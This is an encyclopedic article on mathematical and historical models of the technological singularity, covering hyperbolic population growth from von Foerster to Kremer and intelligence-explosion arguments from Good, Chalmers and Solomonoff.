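# Models of the technological singularity: hyperbolic growth, intelligence explosion and compression

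## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating development breaks with all earlier history. Writers have expected this break to come from growth in population and output, from machines that design better machines, and from minds that run much faster than a human brain. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. A historical break does not require any quantity to become infinite, and assuming that it does causes a good deal of confusion.

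### The word from 1958 to 1993

John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, died in 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as we know it could not continue. Ulam gives the idea only this one sentence, and does not make clear which of the two men put it that way. The sentence contains no date, mechanism or equation, and no mention of intelligent machines.

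The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, later applied the word "singularity" to this idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces a 2001 interview in which Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives his first use in print as a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In that piece he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem in his own profession, that a novelist could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to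 slow things down.

Vinge's readers have drawn on two parts of a black hole as images of the technological singularity. At the centre, the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down, in a phrase of Stephen Hawking's that the Long Now Foundation quotes to explain the metaphor. Around the centre lies the event horizon, a boundary that nothing inside can escape, so an observer outside cannot see in. A technological singularity could involve the failure of a theory without a blocked view, or the reverse.

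The essay that spread the term came ten years later, from a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities at still shorter intervals. He thought such intelligence could come from computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

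### Nine meanings, and how few of them concern growth

Later writers stretched the term further. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that speeds its own improvement
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, past which people cannot foresee events
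- a phase transition to a new form of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which a more and more interconnected system becomes unstable
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time

Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find the last of these plausible.

Grouping related items shortens the list. Self-improving technology is a cause of accelerating change, and superintelligence is what an intelligence explosion would produce. A complexity disaster and an inflexion point are both ways in which one pattern of growth can give way to another, so they belong with the phase transition, or change of regime. The prediction horizon describes the observer's ignorance and could accompany any of the others. Accelerating change, intelligence explosion and change of regime remain as claims about the world, while infinite progress is a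 feature of certain equations. Sandberg notes that, under any of these meanings, the change may be local (one entity or small group gets far ahead of the rest) or global, and may take hours or centuries.

In the public argument of 2026, speakers left the meaning of "singularity" open, so the same claim could refer to different things. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that Altman had been more guarded in a June 2025 essay, which described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with full autonomy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) also declared that the singularity had begun,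 in *Import AI 477*, the text of his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund. He meant only accelerating change, with AI drastically raising the pace of science and technology.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the July declarations in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, arguing that nobody making them had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger of people with machines, and Good's machine that far surpasses every human, and found that none applied. Clark and Marcus disagree less than they seem to, because Clark's claim concerns the pace of research, while Good's definition concerns whether any machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Evidence for one does not settle the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*,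 prefers the horizon image, in which someone falling into a black hole crosses its edge without noticing anything.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Vinge called the change "an exponential runaway", but he gave no equation, and exponential growth does not run away in the mathematician's sense. The differences are easiest to see in a formula that economists use and that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point:

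dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that is growing (population, output, a machine's capability), and dA/dt is its growth per unit of time. The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the current size of A.

When p = 0, A gains the same amount every year, so it grows linearly. When p = 1, the gain is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A gets larger. This growth is super-exponential, and in this equation it always leads to a finite-time singularity, a date t* at which A goes to infinity.

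The case p = 2 shows where the date comes from. Divide both sides of dA/dt = kA² by A², and the equation becomes dA/A² = k dt. Now add up both sides from time 0, when the quantity has the value A₀, to some later time t. The left side comes to 1/A₀ − 1/A and the right side to kt, so

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

The reciprocal of A therefore falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀). A becomes infinite at that time, so this is t*. In terms of t*, the solution is A = 1/(k(t* − t)), a hyperbola, which gives hyperbolic growth its name.

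Since kA₀ is the percentage rate at which A grows at the start, the date of the singularity depends only on that rate. A quantity that starts growing at 10% a year reaches the singularity in ten years. It first doubles after five years, then after another two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, and these intervals add up to ten years. Other exponents above 1 also give a finite date, t* = 1/[(p − 1) × starting rate], so with p = 1.1 the same 10% start reaches the singularity in a hundred years.

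Growth can also outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity. Replace the power of A by a logarithm:

dA/dt = kA·log A

The percentage growth rate is now k·log A, which rises slowly but without limit. This means log A grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential, the exponential of an exponential. With k at 0.1 a year, A squares itself about every seven years. A remains finite after any number of squarings, so no date t* exists. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to powers above 1, partly because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. He justified it by the value of a network such as the internet, where doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the total. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than a singularity when AI improves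 AI, because a singularity would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero.

If each of the three quantities starts at e (about 2.72) and initially grows at 10% a year, then after t years the exponential is e^(1 + 0.1t), the double exponential is e^(e^(0.1t)), and the hyperbola is e/(1 − 0.1t).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
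| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 13.6 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 15.2 | infinite |

Halfway to its singularity, the hyperbola is less than 5% above a curve that has no singularity, so an error of a few per cent in the data would hide the difference. Growth rates diverge somewhat earlier than levels do. The three curves grow at 10%, about 16% and 20% in year 5, and at 10%, about 25% and 100% in year 9. But estimating a growth rate requires comparing two uncertain levels, which magnifies the error. By the time the curves are easy to tell apart, little of the ten years remains.

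### What the infinity stands for

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Most modellers assume that the equation stops describing the world at some time before t*, when a force that was too weak to notice earlier becomes dominant. Exponential models can fail in the same way. For example, an animal population may grow almost exponentially for many generations, until crowding slows its growth and the curve becomes S-shaped.

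The same thing can happen to a hyperbola. Multiplying the growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity in the table by (1 − A/1000) gives it a ceiling of 1,000. This changes almost nothing at first, and the quantity reaches 100 about five weeks later than the pure hyperbola would. At year 10 it is still finite, at roughly 217, and about three months later it has levelled off just under 1,000. The pure hyperbola approximates the quantity well through a rise of more than thirtyfold, then becomes useless as an approximation within weeks.

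Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and financial data, write in a passage quoted by Sandberg that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as when matter passes from one phase to another. The same early curve could lead to a plateau, a collapse or a new round of growth. Sandberg describes a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues in which wealth and innovation grow faster than population, so the equation has a finite-time singularity. They do not think a city could reach it, because resources would run short first. The city would then shrink unless an innovation lifted the constraint and started a new cycle, and each cycle would have to be shorter than the last.

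Some economists would rule out such models from the start. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen set two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite in a finite time, and it must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. In the equation above, an exponent p greater than 1 violates the first condition, and one below 1 violates the second. Only p = 1 meets both, so they conclude that knowledge grows exponentially.

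That argument needs the equation to hold for all time, and Sandberg sees no reason to demand this of a rough model of a complicated process. Theories of gravity have singularities too. In Newton's, the pull between two point masses goes to infinity as the distance between them goes to zero, and astronomers use the theory anyway, at distances where it works. The demand would also prove too much. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilization can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Exponential growth in anything that uses matter or energy is therefore just as impossible in the long run, and economists rightly go on using exponentials. (Knowledge may be an exception, since its limits are less clear.)

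Some infinities are harmless. For example, the average time between a machine's failures goes to infinity when the machine stops failing, but Ord observes that the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%.

So a singularity model can't be dismissed just for being "unphysical". But if the equation fails before t*, then t* can't be treated as the date of an event, and the equation alone doesn't show how far the growth will go. If the ceiling in the example were 10 instead of 1,000, the quantity would not even quadruple. A modeller has to find the ceiling elsewhere, in physics, economics or the workings of the process itself, and has to show that the curve fits the existing data better than less extreme alternatives do.

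How much anyone can show about a singularity depends on what is supposed to drive the growth. In models based on population and output, more people have more ideas and better ideas support more people, so growth speeds up with size and follows a hyperbola. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used such a curve in 1960 to calculate that the singularity would fall on Friday, 13 November 2026. In models of an intelligence explosion, machines take over the design of their own successors, and each generation does the work better or faster than the last. The compression model starts from a fact about speed. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (Cannell, 2011) points out that light seems slower to a mind that thinks faster. According to the model, sufficiently fast minds would find distant places too slow to deal with and would draw together into an ever smaller space.

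## The case for hyperbolic growth of population and output

Crowding slows the growth of most populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly leaves less for the others, and their number levels off. Those who expect hyperbolic growth think people are an exception because they can share ideas. A larger population contains more potential inventors, everyone can use their inventions, and better technology feeds a larger population. On this view, growth has been accelerating for as long as people have made tools, and the rapid growth of modern times continues that trend.

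### Von Foerster's equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a leader in cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves), put the argument into an equation with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their article appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. If people communicate well enough, they argued, humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, and new members strengthen its hand. The growth rate of the population N should therefore rise with N. They gave it the form a₀N^(1/m), with a₀ and m as constants to find from the data. Multiplying this rate by N gives the number of people added each year:

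dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/m)

The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/m, so any positive m leads to a finite-time singularity. The three authors then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. With m at 0.99, p comes to 2.01, almost exactly the value that produces a pure hyperbola. The population doubles in about half of whatever time remains. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

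The predicted date of the singularity had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was showmanship. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 13 November 2026 was both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician. He also notes that an early plan for the article had humanity "choke" on that day, which became "squeezed to death" in print.

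The population fit in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was more serious than the title. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict the date of the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in estimates economists later used. It also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

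The article did not explain how a larger population manages to feed itself. It assumed that having more people helps, used a formula based on that assumption, and reported that the formula fit the data.

### Kremer's derivation

Three decades later, the economist Michael Kremer supplied the missing mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which derived the curve from assumptions about farming, births and research.

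On a fixed amount of land, total output is Y = TN^α, where T is the level of technology, N is the population, and α lies between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra worker adds less output than the last, and income per head, TN^(α − 1), falls as the population rises.

The assumption about births comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per head is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the long run, better technology therefore produces more people and not richer ones, which Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, call the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory. In the simplest version Kremer lets population adjust at once, so that income per head always equals ȳ:

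TN^(α − 1) = ȳ, and therefore N = (T/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

If landowners receive a third of output, 1 − α is one third and N rises with the cube of T. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people.

In the model, each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person and N is population.

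Taking logarithms of the expression for N and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Its growth rate is gN/(1 − α), and multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)]N²

One factor of N is there because people have children and the other because people have ideas.

The economist Charles Jones doubted the research step. World population rose after the Second World War, yet productivity growth stayed level or fell, which suggests that improvements get harder to find. Kremer therefore also considers dT/dt = gNT^φ, where φ measures how much existing technology helps research and equals 1 in his first version. With φ = 0, an invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, but the growth exponent only drops from 2 to 1 + α, or about 1.67 if land's share is one third. At that share, the singularity would disappear only if φ fell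 to −2.

The Malthusian link makes the result robust. Even when each new idea contributes less than the last, it still raises population and therefore the number of inventors. If population stopped responding to technology, only a φ above 1 would give a singularity. Kremer rules out such a φ because it would have made income growth speed up far more in the twentieth century than it did.

### Kremer's tests

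Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole, because a country with few people, such as Belgium, can become rich by using what others invent. His main test therefore compares the growth rate of world population with its size over 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. If technology had advanced independently of population, the line would have been flat. Starting from the 3.02 billion people of 1960, growth at this slope would reach a singularity in about 2023.

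The twentieth century strongly influences that result, but population growth had been speeding up long before. It averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from then to 1600. The early figures are rough guesses. Kremer argues that random errors in them bias the result against the model, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, which links small populations to high growth. Three other sets of estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

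None of this shows that population caused the acceleration, since anything else that sped up over the same period could fit as well. Kremer found a better test. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. The regions began with similar technology, and the larger ones had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus reconnected them.

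| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and even fire-making, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

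The ranking of the regions fits the model better than their population densities do. To match the density of the Old World, Kremer has to assume that growth responds to population more than six times as strongly as in the world regression, and the model then predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas instead of 0.36. He suspects that the estimates of early population are too low, which would narrow the gap. Larger regions also have other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate, and there are too few regions to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors.

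### Coupled equations for population and technology

In Kremer's simple version people fill the available room at once. Andrey Korotayev's model, which Sandberg describes, lets them lag behind:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

The first equation is the crowding law for the fruit flies, except that the ceiling, bT, rises with technology. The second is Kremer's research equation. Together they have an exact hyperbolic solution, N = 1/[c(t* − t)], in which the population stays at a fixed fraction, a/(a + c), of the rising ceiling. If births are slower (a smaller a), this fraction is lower, but the singularity still occurs.

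Korotayev's equations set no limit to how fast people can multiply. Rein Taagepera had included one in 1979, with a growth rate that rises with technology only up to a fixed maximum. His population also uses up resources that do not renew themselves. Technology follows

dT/dt = h[N/(U + N)]^s · T

While N is far below U, more people mean faster progress. Once N is far above U, the bracket is close to 1, further inventors add almost nothing, and technology grows at the constant rate h. Such a population grows hyperbolically at first, and what follows depends on which limit it reaches first. If resources run down, it levels off and probably declines. Recycling prolongs the hyperbolic phase. If N outgrows U while resources last, the population shifts to double-exponential growth. The population in Taagepera's model never becomes infinite, though the change from one kind of growth to another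 can be abrupt.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried to date such a change in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) by fitting power laws to United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998. A plain power law put the singularity in 2078, but curves fixed to 2030, 2040 or 2050 also captured the acceleration, so the data hardly constrained the date. They then added oscillations whose period shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 each cycle as the singularity approaches, by analogy with materials that crack in bursts before they break. This cut the typical error by about three quarters and moved the date to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They checked the result by refitting the curve to eight versions of the data, most of them with a few early or late points missing or one added. All but the version ending in 1970 agreed reasonably well, and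 those seven gave 2052 ± 10.

That ten-year margin measures how much the estimate moves when a few data points change, but it doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. A formula with extra constants will nearly always fit a short data series more closely.

Johansen and Sornette found support in economic data. The Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790, gave 2053, but only after they had discarded most of the fits because their constants fell outside a chosen range. World output also accelerated in a way that suited a date around the middle of the century. Their output series came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, and Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled the gaps in the record by working out income per head from population growth. Output and population are therefore not two independent witnesses. (Robin Hanson himself fitted the series with a succession of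 exponential eras.)

In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, Ron Nielsen (2017) fits plain hyperbolas to population and output since the year 1. His constants imply very different singularity dates, about 2045 for population and 1979 for output, which was decades before he published. Nielsen is more interested in the shape of the curves. The reciprocal of a hyperbola is a straight line, with no bend where stagnation ends and an explosion begins, so he argues that one mechanism must explain both the slow and the fast growth. According to him, population and output both began to depart from their hyperbolas around 1950.

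### Cities and combinations of inventions

The city model of Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which innovations must come faster and faster to prevent a collapse, starts from a city's budget. In Sandberg's account, a city of size N earns resources Y₀N^β. It spends R per unit of size on upkeep, and each new unit of size costs E. What remains after upkeep pays for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

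Wealth and innovation rise faster than population, so β is above 1. Income per resident then grows with the city while upkeep per resident does not, so the surplus available for growth keeps increasing. Large animals show the opposite pattern, since their hearts beat more slowly and they live at a slower pace than small animals.

The time available for each cycle of growth is proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), where N is the city's size when the cycle begins. If β were 1.2, a city that had doubled in size would have 13% less time to find its next innovation. As long as people do the innovating, they will eventually need more time than the cycle allows.

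In a combinatorial model, one invention leads to more because new items come from combinations of existing ones. M items can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so ten items can form 1,023 and twenty can form more than a million. If even a small fixed share of these become new items, the rate at which M grows increases faster than any power of M, and in continuous time M reaches infinity at a finite date.

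Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, apply this idea to population by counting only pairs. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2, so the model produces hyperbolic growth. For output, they use a growth rate proportional to population. The pairs in the population model stand for parents, which is hard to accept because births depend on the number of actual couples, which rises in proportion to N, rather than the number of possible couples. Kremer's second factor of N, which comes from inventors, is easier to defend. However, inventions also fit hyperbolic growth poorly, since Bellina and colleagues find that the number of US patents has grown only exponentially since about 1860.

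Their more useful point is that a hyperbola reaches infinity only if growth feeds back continuously. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and whose annual growth rate is 10% times its current size. In continuous time, it becomes infinite after ten years. If it grows only once a year by the same rule, it is about 6 after ten years and 16,000 after fifteen, and it always stays finite.

The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) describes demographers' objection that the population's doubling time could not fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. Sergey Kapitza later built the limits of human reproduction into the squared law. His version has no singularity, and population growth peaks around 2000.

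### How the population equation failed

The 1960 equation gives more than 25 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was about 8 billion. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on the predicted doomsday, cites the United Nations' estimate of 8.2 billion for 2024. The table compares the equation with the population figures used by Kremer, Johansen and Sornette, and the United Nations.

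| Year | Equation (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | over 60 | 8.2 |

Population exceeded the equation's predictions for three decades, although Harold Dorn, an early critic, had expected the forecast to set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the fall below the predictions to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts population above them in 1994.

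That long agreement was misleading, because the growth rate had peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the roughly 1.6% the equation predicted, and this lead helped offset the shortfall in the 1980s, when population grew by 1.8% a year and the equation predicted about 2.4%. The acceleration had stopped some thirty years before this showed in the totals, which is a reason to judge such models by growth rates rather than levels.

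Hyperbolic population growth ended because fertility fell, not because of shortages. Fertility fell as people grew richer, women gained education and jobs, contraception became easier to get and families moved to cities. Von Foerster and his students had wanted a control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half, but they did not settle how it should work. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without such a mechanism. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

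In Kremer's terms, the link from technology to population broke. People could have used higher output to raise more children, as the Malthusian assumption requires, but they became richer instead.

### Replies to the failure

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population can grow only at a limited speed. As technology accelerates, population at first keeps up, then falls behind, and income per head rises. Above a certain income people have fewer children, so population growth slows. If population N then levels off and φ is 1, technology grows at the constant rate gN, and its growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential. The acceleration therefore causes its own end, without a famine. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) likewise uses a single model to explain both thousands of years of nearly flat living standards and the sharp rise that followed in less than two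 centuries. Neither model produces a singularity, and both were built after the change had happened, so they explain it but did not predict it.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen tries to preserve the hyperbolic model. Biologists distinguish species that produce many offspring and care little for them from species that produce few and invest heavily in each. Heylighen suggests that humanity has moved towards the second strategy since the 1970s. In Korotayev's research equation, dT/dt = cNT, the growth of population (N) would then matter less and the growth of technology (T) more, because better-educated people contribute more per head. Nielsen found that output left its hyperbola at about the same time as population, which is evidence against this shift having fully made up for the fall in births.

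Johansen and Sornette read the slowdown as a sign that the change of regime has already begun. They compare it to a spinning coin, which speeds up as it settles and would in theory turn infinitely fast, but friction stops it just before. They date the peak in population growth to 1970, about 80 years before their predicted singularity, and that gap is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any evidence, because either further acceleration or a slowdown would count as confirmation.

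Machines offer a more testable way back to hyperbolic growth. Johansen and Sornette show that technology and capital can together reach a finite-time singularity even if population is fixed. If technology T follows dT/dt = BT^θC^η, where C is capital, and people invest a constant share of output in capital, the condition is θ + η > 1, so neither exponent has to exceed 1 by itself. For ordinary laboratory equipment, η is small because people have to operate it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could change this. He argues that higher output used to produce more people and therefore more researchers, but that this loop stalled when richer people stopped having larger families. AI that does research would let money buy researchers directly, whatever happens to the birth rate.

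## The case for an intelligence explosion

A company that uses AI for research can add researchers by copying a program, and improving the program improves every copy. But the oldest argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines becoming better designers than the people who built them, not on the number of researchers.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His argument appears in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, and most of its fifty or so pages deal with memory, language and meaning. The intelligence explosion takes up one short passage, which contains four steps:

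1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He expected one by 2000.

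Step 4 needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself. The same argument applies to each later generation, but it doesn't show how large each improvement will be.

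### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. A superintelligent machine would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

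1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is compatible with a slow transition. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

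He has two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100. The premise looks less speculative now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

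The second premise requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind, although it could run faster and might teach researchers enough to find another method. Machine learning, which produced today's AI systems, is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A critic of the premise would have to suppose that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can create.

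The third premise introduces Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, intelligence can grow without limit but still too slowly to matter. With gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, where each is 10% divided by the number of the generation, a hundredfold increase would take more than 10¹⁹ generations.

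Chalmers considers this thesis the most promising target for critics. He adds that it needs to hold only for one type of system over perhaps a hundred generations, not for every possible machine or forever. When he later replied to 26 papers about his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

A different objection is that intelligence may not be a single measurable thing. Even if it is, gains that stay constant on one scale can shrink on another. Chalmers replies that the argument works with any ability that helps to create more of itself. Programming is a plausible example, since better programmers can write better programs for programming. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they depend on programming, and scientific ability more plausibly depends on it than a capacity for happiness does. This makes the argument stronger but its conclusion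 narrower, because an explosion in programming ability need not bring superhuman judgement in everything else.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Chalmers's argument contains no dates. The simplest way to get one is to make the designers faster rather than cleverer. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so their next two years of subjective time (time measured by how much thinking they do) last only one year by the clock. The doubling after that takes half a year, and

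2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers quotes this version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who no longer endorses it, and traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built his own equations around the number of researchers. He assumed that machines with human ability in computer science already exist and that people keep buying more of them:

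dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending. At R = 1, one year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. A is a constant here, which Solomonoff chose so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. This gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

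The second equation is the same as dx/dt = ACx. Dividing this by the first gives dx/dC = AC/R, so x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/2R. Putting that back into the first equation leaves an equation for C alone:

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

The time until C becomes infinite is the integral of 1/[A(C² − 1)/2 + R] from C = 1 to infinity. This equals [2/(As)] × arctan s, where s = √(2R/A − 1). At R = 0.01 the number under the root is negative, and a logarithm replaces the arctangent. The resulting dates are slightly earlier than the ones Solomonoff printed, which Sandberg repeats.

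| Spending rate R | Years to singularity, as printed | Years to singularity, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because human researchers keep lowering the price of computing. Most of the growth comes very late. At R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and nearly ten years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the singularity.

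Solomonoff used R = 0.1 for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 brains' worth, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Falling prices would bring this down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to a singularity in about 2036, provided that someone had also worked out how to program the machines. He thought a hundredfold increase very likely, though he didn't believe in the infinity. He compared the effect of such an increase to relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and computers all arriving in the same year.

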